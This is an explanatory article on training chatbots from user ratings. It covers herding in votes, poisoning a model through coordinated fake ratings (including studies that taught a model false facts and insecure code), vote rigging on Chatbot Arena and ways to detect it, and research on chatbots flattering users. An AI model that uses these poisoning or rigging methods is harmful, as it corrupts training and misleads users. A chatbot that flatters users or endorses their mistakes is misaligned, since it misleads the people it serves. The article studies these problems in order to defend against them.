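The largest recent example is *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team trained reward models on about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange. They picked two answers to the same question at random and labelled the one with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as better, taking the votes at face value. With more data, the reward models got steadily better at spotting answers with planted errors. Using the result in Qwen's training pipeline improved scores on in-house tests by 4% to 8%. These votes clearly carry a lot of information about quality,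 despite any herding.

Upvotes have other weaknesses too. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023), a reward model trained only on Stack Exchange upvotes scored well-sourced AI answers below irrelevant answers taken from related questions. Copying probably has little to do with this. People vote on answers to the question in front of them, so the voting data contains few examples of answers to the wrong question.

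Public rankings can also lead users to copy one another. If an app lists chatbot characters by popularity, new users will try the ones at the top, as listeners did with the songs, and those characters will supply more of the rated conversations. Meta limits this effect by letting no character supply more than 3% of a training sample. Rankings of models by public vote carry a similar risk if voters can see which model wrote an answer and already know its rank.

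Finally, keeping ratings private can't prevent people from influencing one another outside the app. If a complaint that a new model has become cold goes viral, thousands of users may start looking for coldness and tap thumbs-down when they find it, without ever seeing another person's rating.

The experiments show that people herd when they vote publicly, and companies are known to train on public votes. But no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much herding changes a trained chatbot by any of these routes.

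### Why a thousand votes can be worth twenty

Copying makes a total look more certain than it is. If n people rate an answer and r is the correlation between any two raters' errors, the average of their ratings is only as precise as the average of this many independent ratings:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from comparing variances. With independent raters, the variance of the average is v/n, where v is the variance of one rating. If their errors are correlated, each rater shares some error with the n − 1 others, and the variance becomes (v/n)(1 + (n − 1)r). Setting this equal to v/m and solving for m gives the effective sample size.

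| Raters | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 20 |

If the ratings of any two raters have a correlation of 0.05, which you would hardly notice, 1,000 raters provide only about as much information as 20 independent ones. Another 999,000 raters would add almost nothing, because the effective number of raters can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. If half of the 1,000 raters approve of an answer, a company that treats their ratings as independent will report a margin of error of 3 percentage points, when the true margin is about 22.

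When all pairs of raters are equally correlated, no way of weighting them beats the plain average. An aggregation rule can do better only if it uses information about who copied whom. The formula also applies to errors that nobody copied. If users all believe the same confidently stated mistake, their private ratings are correlated too, so hiding the counts won't help.

Spreading votes over more answers does help, provided luck on one answer is independent of luck on the others. With r = 0.05, a thousand votes on one answer are worth 20 independent votes. Twenty votes on each of 50 answers are worth about 10 per answer, or more than 500 in total. This may be part of why the 15 million Stack Exchange pairs worked so well, since a lucky first vote on one question is unrelated to luck on the next. A consistent advantage for quick answers would not average out this way.

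Even a large Reddit vote can carry little information about which images people prefer. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, used data from a game in which people saw two Reddit images and chose the one they preferred. They found that the vote totals predicted the next person's choice only as well as a poll of 2.39 people would, although most of the images had hundreds or thousands of votes. This can't all be due to herding, since images also win votes through timing and visibility, and the players may have had different tastes from Reddit's voters.

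### Hiding, shuffling, waiting and discounting

When raters copy one another, their own judgements are often missing from the data, as with the third person at the urn, so preventing herding is better than correcting for it afterwards.

The simplest way to stop raters from copying one another is to hide the vote counts until a person has voted. Glenski and Weninger describe an earlier comparison of two sites, in which opinions followed regular patterns on the site that hid previous ratings but ended up either neutral or in a polarised consensus on the site that showed them. Hiding the counts has a drawback, because readers use them to decide what is worth reading. Chatbot companies don't have this problem, since users don't need a vote count to find the answer to their own question.

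Showing items in random order stops early winners from getting all the attention. In another experiment that Glenski and Weninger summarise, random order produced the least biased ratings, whereas ranking by popularity gave highly inconsistent results. But random order also showed people a lot of uninteresting material, and they engaged less. A site could use random order on only a small share of its pages and use the votes from those pages for training.

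As a compromise, a forum might hide scores for the first day, or until an answer has 20 votes, so that early votes are independent and later readers still get some guidance. Until the scores appear, readers can't use them to tell good answers from bad ones. After that, voters can still copy one another, so a company that wants independent ratings should train only on the early votes, which means discarding most of the votes on popular answers.

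Once people have voted, discounting is the only one of these remedies that can still be used. A crude way to discount is to give later votes less weight, but later voters sometimes know more, for instance because someone has since found a bug in the code. This weighting also makes the first few votes more valuable to anyone trying to cheat.

Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, use a more careful version. They model the chance that a vote is positive as

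σ(q + λR + νL + β/(1 + D))

where q is the answer's quality, R the share of earlier votes that were positive, L its relative length and D its position on the page. After fitting this to the order in which votes arrived, they estimate how people would have voted if every answer had stood at the top with evenly split votes. A vote that follows the majority then counts for less, and one that goes against it counts for more. Take one answer that gets three upvotes followed by three downvotes, and another whose votes alternate. Both have a net score of zero, but the method rates the first one lower, because its downvotes came from people who disagreed with the crowd.

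Across 120 Stack Exchange communities, in 81% of cases the adjusted ranking agreed better with GPT-4o's judgement of helpfulness than the raw votes did. The agreement was still weak. In the politics community, the rank correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

The method also can't always distinguish herding from honest agreement. Liu and colleagues found high conformity in mathematical communities and low conformity in politics, whereas the 2013 experiment found clear herding in politics. Liu and colleagues attribute the mathematical result to the subject being exact and provable, but if voters agree because a proof is correct, their agreement is evidence of quality and shouldn't be discounted. A company could check by showing a random sample of answers, without vote counts, to people who haven't seen them before. This would cost money, but a few hundred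 fresh judgements would show whether the discount had removed copying or penalised answers that deserved their votes.

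## Guarding against coordinated raters and fake accounts

People who copy one another usually mean no harm, but others rate dishonestly to try to make the next version of a chatbot say something it otherwise wouldn't. Security researchers call it *data poisoning* when someone deliberately adds bad examples to the data a model learns from.

The attacker could be one determined user who has a grudge or wants the chatbot to repeat a joke. That person has time but only one real account, plus any fake ones they create. A crowd with a cause, such as a politician's supporters, may have thousands of real accounts and no need for fake ones. A commercial rival has money to buy accounts or pay people to rate. It might want the chatbot to recommend its product, or it might make its own chatbot and want this one to get worse.

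Coordinated raters and people running fake accounts can choose what to ask and how to rate the answer, but they can't write the answer. They can therefore reward only what the model already says or what they can get it to say. This limit matters a lot, though it doesn't make chatbots safe.

### Teaching a model something false

Poisoning works very well when attackers can write the answers as well as rate them. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model praise or criticise names such as Coca Cola and Pfizer. They added fake pairs of answers to two public datasets, marking the answer they wanted as the better one. These pairs made up 1% of one dataset and about 5% of the other. The resulting reward models scored answers with the planted opinion above good ordinary answers 80% to 95% of the time. After three rounds of training against those reward models,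 the attack had worked in 18 of 24 cases. Planted praise usually spread to almost every answer, relevant or not, while planted criticism was harder to teach.

One of the two datasets was Stanford's collection of Reddit comments. Anyone on Reddit can both write answers and vote on them, so companies that train on public forums face a stronger attacker than companies that train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

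*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested the weaker attacker, who has only prompts and a rating button. The researchers, mostly at MIT, worked mainly with Zephyr-7B-beta, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and checked their results on a Qwen model of the same size. Their prompts got the model to produce the false statement some of the time, and they gave those responses a thumbs-up. These ratings made up 10% of a training set of 2,000 ratings. The rest came from a standard preference dataset, which stood in for other users' feedback. They then trained the model with KTO, the method that learns from single yes/no ratings.

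After the attack, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal over a true one 65% of the time, up from 5%. For fake financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a short test of general knowledge were around 60%, compared with 63% before training, so a company that looked only at such tests would not have noticed the attack.

The false facts mostly disappeared when the researchers asked an open question instead, such as what the animal was. The model went back to its original answer even when 40% of 5,000 ratings were poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Attackers had much less influence when they could only rate the model's own words than when they could write the training examples directly, which made the model repeat the falsehood in 93% of open answers.

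The attack was more effective when the researchers rewarded insecure code. This code skipped a check on whether a website is genuine, which lets someone intercept the data. With the standard 200 poisoned ratings, the model wrote code with this flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it has already learned than to teach it a new fact. If so, the bigger danger from dishonest ratings is that they make a model's existing flaws more frequent.

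These results warrant caution because the models were small and the researchers trained them directly on the ratings, whereas many companies put a reward model and a lot of other data in between. The training method also matters. With DPO, the false choices came to only 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, but it looks much weaker.

### Why honest ratings may not drown out fake ones

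A few hundred fake ratings can distort a reward model even when there are millions of honest ones. They would barely change a single overall average, but a reward model learns how people rate particular kinds of answer, and a rare subject may have hardly any honest ratings to outweigh the fake ones.

Suppose a company has a million ratings, and just 20 of them are for answers claiming that a small brand of bicycle helmet failed a safety test. The claim is false, and only 2 of the 20 are thumbs-up. A rival now adds 200 more thumbs-up:

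before: 2 / 20 = 10% approval
after: 202 / 220 = 92% approval

The fake ratings are only 0.02% of the total. If the company collects another nine million ratings about recipes, homework and holidays, approval of the helmet claim is still 92%. What would help is more honest ratings of the same claim. If 10% of honest raters approve of it, the company needs more than 250 of them to bring approval below half. (A real reward model also learns from related subjects, so honest ratings of other helmet answers would help a little.)

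Hillel and colleagues also varied the amounts of poisoned and ordinary ratings. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the fake financial news 73% of the time. They think this is because the poisoned ratings all push in one direction, while ordinary ratings push in unrelated directions and don't cancel them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the effect of poisoned training data more generally also depends on the number of bad examples, not their share of the total.

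Training longer on the same poisoned data doesn't remove the poison's effect either. *DPOison-VL* (2026) poisoned 8% of the preference data for a small model that handles images and text. The effect had mostly appeared by the second pass through the data and was still there after the fifth. Later training on clean data might work better, but the experiment didn't test that.

Dilution does work if the company trains on a random sample. If it keeps one rating in a hundred, about two of the rival's 200 remain. Weighting ratings to make up for users who don't rate can give fake ratings more influence, just as it does accidental ones.

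### Rigging the votes on Chatbot Arena

Attackers may also want to change which model people think is best. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn these votes into a ranking. A high rank is good publicity, so model makers have a reason to cheat. Hiding the models' names is meant to make that difficult.

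In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) could tell whether a particular model had written an anonymous answer, with over 95% accuracy for most models, using little more than word counts. They then simulated adding dishonest votes to 1.7 million real ones, without touching the live site. For the models in second to fifth place, moving up one place took between about 300 and 1,200 votes. Moving from fifth to first took about 3,100 votes and about 206,000 conversations, because the simulated attacker voted only when the favoured model appeared, which was rare.

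*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker needn't wait for the favoured model to appear in a match. Bradley-Terry fits all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also help. If a close rival loses to a weak model, the rival's score drops and the favoured model may overtake it. In simulations on about 1.7 million votes, a few hundred such votes could improve a model's rank. With 20,000 votes the gain was about 10 places, compared with 4 for an attacker who voted only on the favoured model's own matches.

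A few votes can change a ranking because neighbouring models often have nearly equal scores. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found that reversing three well-chosen votes out of 57,477 changed which model came first. Making the new order statistically clear took about thirteen times as many changes on average. Random changes barely affected the ranking.

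Before Huang and colleagues approached it, Arena had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and a system for spotting malicious users. It also discarded votes when an answer revealed the model's name. While working with them, it began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. At that time, Arena knew of no attempt to rig the ranking.

The main text ranking has since grown to over 5 million votes, which makes it harder to move. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the number of dishonest votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total, so an attacker facing three times as many honest votes needs about three times as many dishonest ones. Arena's newer rankings, such as those for code and search, have far fewer votes, around 100,000.

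Fleisig and colleagues also describe two attacks that bot checks don't stop. A company can submit copies of models that usually beat its rivals but lose to its own model. Or its supporters can ask only the kinds of question their favourite model answers best, and then vote honestly. In simulations on about 100,000 votes, each attack moved models up by as much as 15 places, and the two together moved one model up 45. Giving less weight to matches won by weak models reduced the largest gain for the copying attack from 15 places to 8, though the average gain rose slightly. To counter skewed questions, they suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight.

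Arena has also changed what it counts. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since May 2026 it has counted votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into comparisons, correcting for two biases, one of them a preference for the answer on the left. In June it added a ranking of AI agents that uses behaviour such as file downloads and retries. None of the changelog's entries from late April to October 2026 mentions removing rigged votes, and *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy as of April 2026, doesn't describe any account checks. Arena may well still be running such checks, since a site has good reasons not to publish the details.

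Changing a ranking is much easier than changing a trained model's behavior. A tiny change in scores is enough to make two nearly tied models publicly swap places, but an equally tiny change in a reward model would usually leave the chatbot's answers as they were. An attacker's conversations could still end up in training data, though, because Arena shares conversations with the makers of unreleased models to help them improve those models.

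### What each defence stops and what it misses

Huang and colleagues suggest judging defences by how expensive they make an attack. For a chatbot, where the attacker already knows which model is answering, their formula comes down to this:

cost = (N / m) × price of an account + N × price of a rating

Here N is the number of ratings the attacker needs, and m is the number the company will count from one account. Account checks, such as requiring a phone number, raise the price of an account, and a cap on ratings per account lowers m. Each measure is weak without the other, because an attacker can get around a cap by opening more accounts if they are free, and needs to buy only one account if it can rate without limit.

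Suppose the helmet company's rival needs 200 ratings and each account costs $5, a made-up price. Without a cap on ratings per account, the rival needs one account and pays $5. If the company counts only two ratings per account, the rival needs 100 accounts and pays $500. That would deter someone doing it for fun, but not a business. Neither the cap nor the cost of accounts stops a crowd of real people, who already have accounts and would each use only one or two ratings.

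The cap should apply to each subject as well as to each user's total. Otherwise somebody could spend a generous yearly allowance on a single helmet. Caps do have a cost, because they also hold back the pharmacist who patiently corrects hundreds of answers about drugs. (Some ways of combining ratings, such as taking the median, limit each person's influence without a separate cap.)

Companies can also exclude ratings when the prompt dictated the answer. If a user supplies a sentence and the model repeats it, a thumbs-up is weak evidence that the sentence is true. Dropping those ratings would block much of what Hillel and colleagues did. But many honest users ask a chatbot to translate or edit their own text, so the company would want to keep those ratings for judging the writing and ignore them for judging the facts. The filter also misses an attacker who asks normal questions and waits for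 the model to make the mistake they want. This is slow when the mistake involves an invented animal, but it would be much quicker for a security flaw that the model already produces now and then.

Looking for accounts that rate alike catches attackers who do little to disguise their votes. Huang and colleagues compared each user's votes with those of a typical honest user. This exposed people who always backed one model and otherwise voted at random, but missed those who followed the public ranking in all other matches. Publishing a slightly scrambled ranking would catch them too, though it would also make the ranking less accurate for everyone. Min and colleagues found that when an attacker cast about a fifth of the votes normally, the detection rate for one of their attacks fell to 20%, while the attacker kept more than 85% of the gain. When they discarded votes that went against the expected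 result, their attacks still gained at least 6 places, compared with about 10 without the filter.

These detectors would have even less data on chatbot users. If people rate 0.6% of answers, as they did in Google's coding assistant, someone who sends ten messages a day gives about two ratings a month, too few to show a suspicious pattern. The company would have to look for groups of accounts that rate the same narrow subject in the same week, or that share payment details or devices.

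Trusted raters, such as annotators with time to look things up, can catch false claims however many accounts support them. It makes more sense for them to check ratings where approval has jumped on a narrow subject, or where they and the public disagree, than to check ratings at random. In the helmet example, a random check of 10,000 ratings out of a million would include only about two of the rival's 200. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) similarly recommends keeping a second ranking from verified users beside the open public one and treating any gap between them as a warning sign.

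A chatbot company could do the same with two reward models, one trained on public ratings and one on annotators' judgments. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that a clean reward model rarely picked the planted answers, at least until they made up most of the options. Trusted raters help less when there is no fact to check, and they may miss subtle flaws in code.

The last chance to catch poisoning before release is to test whether the new model endorses claims that the old one didn't. General exams won't show this, since scores didn't change in the MIT experiments. A better test would ask both versions about the claims that gained the most approval since the last update. It would use both multiple-choice and open questions, because the false facts showed up mainly in multiple choice, while the insecure code showed up in both. This test would miss any claim that nobody thought to include. It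 also takes time, so it would be difficult for a company like Cursor, which sometimes releases a new version every five hours.

### When the crowd means it

Suppose that in one weekend, 3,000 people give a thumbs-down to a model's answers about a new tax. They all have real accounts, and most have never rated anything before. An activist group may have told them to do it, or the model may have got the tax wrong and people who had to fill in the form noticed.

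A brigade and a sincere crowd could submit identical ratings at identical times. They differ in what people said to one another beforehand and whether they believe their own ratings, and the company's logs contain neither. Members of an organised campaign may also sincerely think the answers are bad. Similarly, in Fleisig and colleagues' simulations, supporters who choose favourable questions and then vote honestly never cast a false vote. A detector that deletes sudden bursts of similar ratings will therefore sometimes delete very useful complaints.

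The company can decide what to do without working out people's motives. It can ask an expert whether the answers about the tax are correct, and survey a random sample of the other users who ask about the tax to see whether they are also unhappy. If the answers are wrong, the company should fix them even if a campaign organised the complaints. If the answers are right and most users are satisfied, 3,000 people shouldn't outweigh everyone else, however sincere they are. This is the same self-selection problem as with any other group that rates more than its share.

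### Has anyone done this to a real chatbot?

No company appears to have published a case in which coordinated ratings changed a deployed chatbot. The best-known precedent is Microsoft's Tay. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts that Microsoft shut Tay down after 16 hours in 2016 because trolls had got it to post offensive tweets. They did that by talking to it, though, and there is no sign that ratings played a part. Meta's BlenderBot team encountered users who set out to make trouble but did not report an organised campaign.

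Some people certainly have a motive to manipulate ratings. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), which looks at how hostility to AI turns into action, cites Poison Fountain, a project that tries to feed AI companies bad training text. People also bet money on Arena's rankings, and one person has claimed online to have rigged votes to win these bets. Arena replied that its defences would have dealt with the votes, and neither side seems to have published enough evidence to settle the dispute.

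The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Companies rarely say what they find in their ratings, and a successful attack on a rare subject would be hard to notice from outside. If 200 fake ratings had trained a chatbot to say that a small company's helmets were unsafe, the chatbot's test scores would look normal and hardly anyone would ask it about the helmets.

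## Checking whether well-rated answers are good answers

A thumbs-up can come from a real person who copied nobody and meant it, and still reward a bad answer. The button shows that somebody liked the answer. A company that trains on it is betting that people also like answers that are correct and that do them some good later. These made-up cases show how the bet can fail:

| What the chatbot does | Liked? | Correct? | Good for the user later? |
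|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees that a freelancer owes no tax on a side job | Yes | No | No |
| Polishes a furious message to the user's sister | Yes | Nothing to check | No, the user regrets sending it |
| Solves a student's homework the night before an exam | Yes | Yes | No, the student fails |
| Tells a new writer that the plot of a novel makes no sense | No | Yes | Yes |

A fact-checker would catch the error in the tax answer, approve the homework and find nothing to check in the message to the sister. A company therefore has to check separately whether an answer is correct and whether it later helps the user. The novelist's thumbs-down also matters, because training on it makes the model less likely to give honest criticism.

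### Do people reward flattery?

Most of the evidence on this gap concerns sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in people's own preferences. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which paid workers had picked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which fitted the user's beliefs better. The researchers then fitted a formula to the workers' choices:

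P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither does. Each α measures how much that feature counts. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, and truthfulness also helped. But the effects were modest, with no single feature changing an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

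They also collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote answers that either endorsed or corrected each one. The reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's chatbot at the time, scored the flattering answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the flattering answers, which were the best of 4,096 attempts, while the bare corrections didn't explain why the user was wrong. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the flattering answer higher 45% of the time. Paid raters also mostly preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

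Those raters didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes look more like ignorance than vanity. Better-informed raters would avoid mistakes caused by ignorance, but people who enjoy hearing that they are right may keep rewarding answers that agree with them even after seeing the facts.

### Meta's test on 41,783 examples

A chatbot is often right to agree with a user, for example when the user says that water boils at a lower temperature up a mountain. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore counts only *inappropriate agreement*, which means endorsing a user's claim, preference or view of themselves when the situation calls for a correction, a caveat or some resistance.

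To measure it, they had a language model grade each example in two steps. The model first labelled the user's claims, for instance as valid, invalid, unsupported or contested. It then rated the answer's agreeableness on a seven-step scale, from a strong challenge (0) to explicit endorsement (6). An answer was flagged for inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed challenging, and for inappropriate pushback if it strongly challenged a valid claim.

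The researchers applied the grader to three collections of human choices and kept the 41,783 examples in which the user had made a claim. Of these, 18,060 came from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from votes on Chatbot Arena, and 10,964 from Community Alignment. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries chose the best of four answers, and the researchers compared each chosen answer with the rejected ones.

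| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Overall gap (more minus less) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap on valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap on invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
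| Gap in inappropriate agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Gap in inappropriate pushback | −2.5 | −4.1 | −0.7 |

People's taste for flattery is not the whole explanation for why training on their choices produces flattering chatbots. Their overall preference for agreeable answers is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right and the chatbot should have agreed. Preferred answers wrongly agreed with the user only about 2 points more often than the answers they beat, and in Community Alignment the difference was practically zero. People also disliked chatbots that argued with valid claims, which is reasonable.

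The Chatbot Arena column is still worrying. The largest gap that Bhattacharjee and colleagues report for Arena, in any combination of validity and subject, is +23.4, for invalid claims about morals and relationships, although they stress that the preference for agreement is concentrated where agreement is appropriate. Arena voters are also the ones who most resemble ordinary chatbot users, because they judge answers to their own questions. Someone who has treated a friend badly and says the friend deserved it seems to prefer the answer that takes their side. The +23.4 estimate could be rough, because the researchers report any group with more than 100 comparisons, and a group barely above that size would have a margin of error of about 14 points. The −2.3 may also be no different from zero.

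Arena users with invalid claims slightly favoured the less agreeable answer when they seemed open to disagreement, with a gap of −3.5. American annotators in Community Alignment, though trained, favoured the more agreeable answer on invalid factual claims, with a gap of +10.1. The three collections differ in who rates, what they ask about and what instructions they get, and the study can't show which of these differences matters most.

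The grader matched human verdicts on about 92% of test examples, but when the researchers regraded the data with two other language models, any two graders agreed on the flag for inappropriate agreement only 71% to 78% of the time. By all three graders' labels, people preferred the more agreeable answer overall in every dataset. Grading errors unrelated to which answer people chose would make the measured gap too small. For example, a grader that is right 85% of the time, both on answers with inappropriate agreement and on those without it, would shrink a true gap of 3 points to about 2 (3 × (0.85 + 0.85 − 1) = 2.1).

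### How a weak preference can become a strong habit

A small average preference can still change a model a lot, because a reward model is much more consistent than the people it learns from. Take the pairs in HH-RLHF and Arena where one answer was more agreeable than the other. People chose the agreeable one about 59% of the time, which in the Bradley-Terry model is a difference in score of:

log(0.59 / 0.41) ≈ 0.36

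Suppose the reward model learns to add 0.36 to an answer's score whenever it agrees with the user. People preferred the answer that disagreed 41% of the time, but when two answers are otherwise equally good, the reward model always scores the agreeable one higher, and training moves the chatbot towards it. A correction scores higher only if its other merits are worth more than 0.36.

A sufficiently capable reward model would learn to give the bonus for agreement only when the user is right, but it's less clear whether real ones do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a dataset full of valid claims might reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to favor agreement in general. They didn't test this by training a model on the human choices.

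Earlier results were mixed. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two kinds of sycophancy decreased, presumably because the reward model also rewarded truthfulness. But Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes during reinforcement learning. It was already sycophantic before that stage, so preferences can't be the only cause.

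A further experiment at Meta shows that the effect of a small preference in the training scores can grow as training continues, so the length of training matters as well as the size of the preference. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from an AI judge, whose instructions emphasised either a value such as supportiveness or its opposite. After 10 training steps, the models trained for the values wrongly agreed with users 0.3 points more often than those trained for the opposites. The difference was 1.1 points after 250 steps and 3.0 after 1,000. The researchers had chosen 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble. When they tried random values, the models trained for them wrongly agreed more often in some cases and less often in others. For this reason, and because no human ratings were involved, the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect would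 be in a company's real pipeline.

### Advice that people like and may regret

Arena voters' preference for agreement was strongest in moral and personal advice, where nobody can look up the right answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how flattering advice affects people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

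People rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to come back for similar advice, by 13% in the experiment about real conflicts. The flattery also made people feel more in the right, by 25% for real conflicts and by 43% and 62% for imagined ones. It made them less willing to apologise or put things right, by 10% for real conflicts and by 21% and 28% for imagined ones. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one.

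One of the experiments also varied the reply's supposed author. People rated the reply lower when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much, so a low rating doesn't mean the advice had no effect.

The main weakness is that the experiments compared flattery only with disapproval and had no neutral reply. Part of the difference in ratings may come from people disliking being told off, and a chatbot that asked how the other person saw things might have scored as well as the flattering one. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which suggests that a company could check for this. The experiments also measured what people intended to do rather than what they did. We can reasonably guess that an apology would have helped the friendships, but we don't know, especially for the real conflicts, where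 no outsider had ruled on who was at fault.

*Who's in Charge?* found the same pattern in real thumbs ratings. It looked for conversations with Claude that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that weren't really theirs, or to actions they wouldn't stand by. Among the rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, and this held across subjects. Severe cases are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, Anthropic counted about 1 in 1,300 for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

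Observational data can't show that the risky answers caused the higher ratings, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. But Cheng and colleagues assigned the replies at random, so the two studies offset each other's weaknesses fairly well.

Anthropic's reward model did not favour harmful answers as users' raw thumbs ratings did, but it did not filter them out either. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out this kind of harmful answer, generated 32 answers to each, and used the model, which was trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, to pick the best. The share of harmful answers among its picks stayed about the same however many answers it had to choose from.

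### Long answers and cheerful models on Chatbot Arena

Public rankings offer another test of whether popularity tracks quality, because the same voters judge hundreds of models and anyone can measure what the winning answers have in common. Even when nobody rigs the votes, long and nicely formatted answers have an advantage. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who worked on the site, estimated its size in a 2024 post called *Does Style Matter?*. They added style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

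P(A beats B) = σ(rA − rB + γd)

Here rA and rB are the two models' scores, and d is the difference in style between their answers, such as how much longer A's is, measured in standard deviations. Fitting γ along with the scores separates votes a model wins by its style from votes it wins in other ways. The fitted γ was about 0.25 for length and 0.03 or less for headings, bold text and lists.

If two models are equally good but one writes answers that are a standard deviation longer, that model wins σ(0.25), or 56%, of the votes. This gives it a lead of about 43 points on the site's scale, more than enough to reorder models that are nearly tied. When the researchers removed the effect, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose.

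The best-known case came in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417, enough for second place. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and didn't release. Arena published a sample of the experimental version's contests, in which it wrote long, chatty answers with plenty of emoji. When Arena added the downloadable version to the ranking, it came 32nd. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised. It also tightened its rules on which models companies can enter.

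Correcting for style would not have exposed the problem, since it moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth. Either that version was much better than the released one, or it appealed to voters in ways that a count of words and headings doesn't measure. Arena's researchers later published a similar correction for emoji and cheerful tone, and in 2025 the site made the style-corrected ranking its default.

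These corrections have two limits. A longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more, and the formula may penalise useful detail along with padding. Removing the effect of style also doesn't make the rest of the vote a measure of truth, since the corrections don't lower the rating of a short, plain answer that tells users what they want to hear.

A company can use the same method to train a reward model. It includes length and formatting in the formula when fitting people's ratings, then leaves them out when scoring the chatbot's answers. The chatbot then gains nothing from padding itself, although it could still learn to be charming in ways that nobody measured.

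### Checking a sample

To find out where its own ratings go wrong, a company can have annotators check a sample of rated answers, with time and sources to do it properly. They shouldn't see the ratings. For each answer they record whether the user's claim was right and whether the chatbot agreed with it. Suppose they check 1,000 answers and find this:

| | Answers | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| User right, chatbot agrees | 700 | 630 (90%) |
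| User right, chatbot disagrees | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| User wrong, chatbot agrees | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| User wrong, chatbot corrects | 100 | 60 (60%) |

Among users who were wrong, the thumbs-up rate is 20 points higher for the flattering answer than for the correction. The company would miss this if it only compared good answers (agreeing with users who are right and correcting those who are wrong) with bad ones. Overall, good answers get a thumbs-up 86% of the time and bad ones 60%, so the ratings look healthy, but the 700 easy cases dominate those averages.

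With 100 answers in each of the last two rows, the margin of error on that difference is about 12 points, so a small audit can detect a gap of 20. A random sample may contain few users who are wrong. If so, the company should deliberately include more of them. It should also report results separately for each subject, because the Meta results suggest that approval might track quality well for factual questions and badly for quarrels with friends, and an average over both would hide that difference.

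Self-selection can distort the table too. If users storm off after a correction without rating it, the 60% is too high.

### Asking again once the outcome is known

A week later, the user can tell whether the message to the sister was a good idea, but fact-checkers can't. A *hindsight rating* is one that a person gives after seeing how things turned out.

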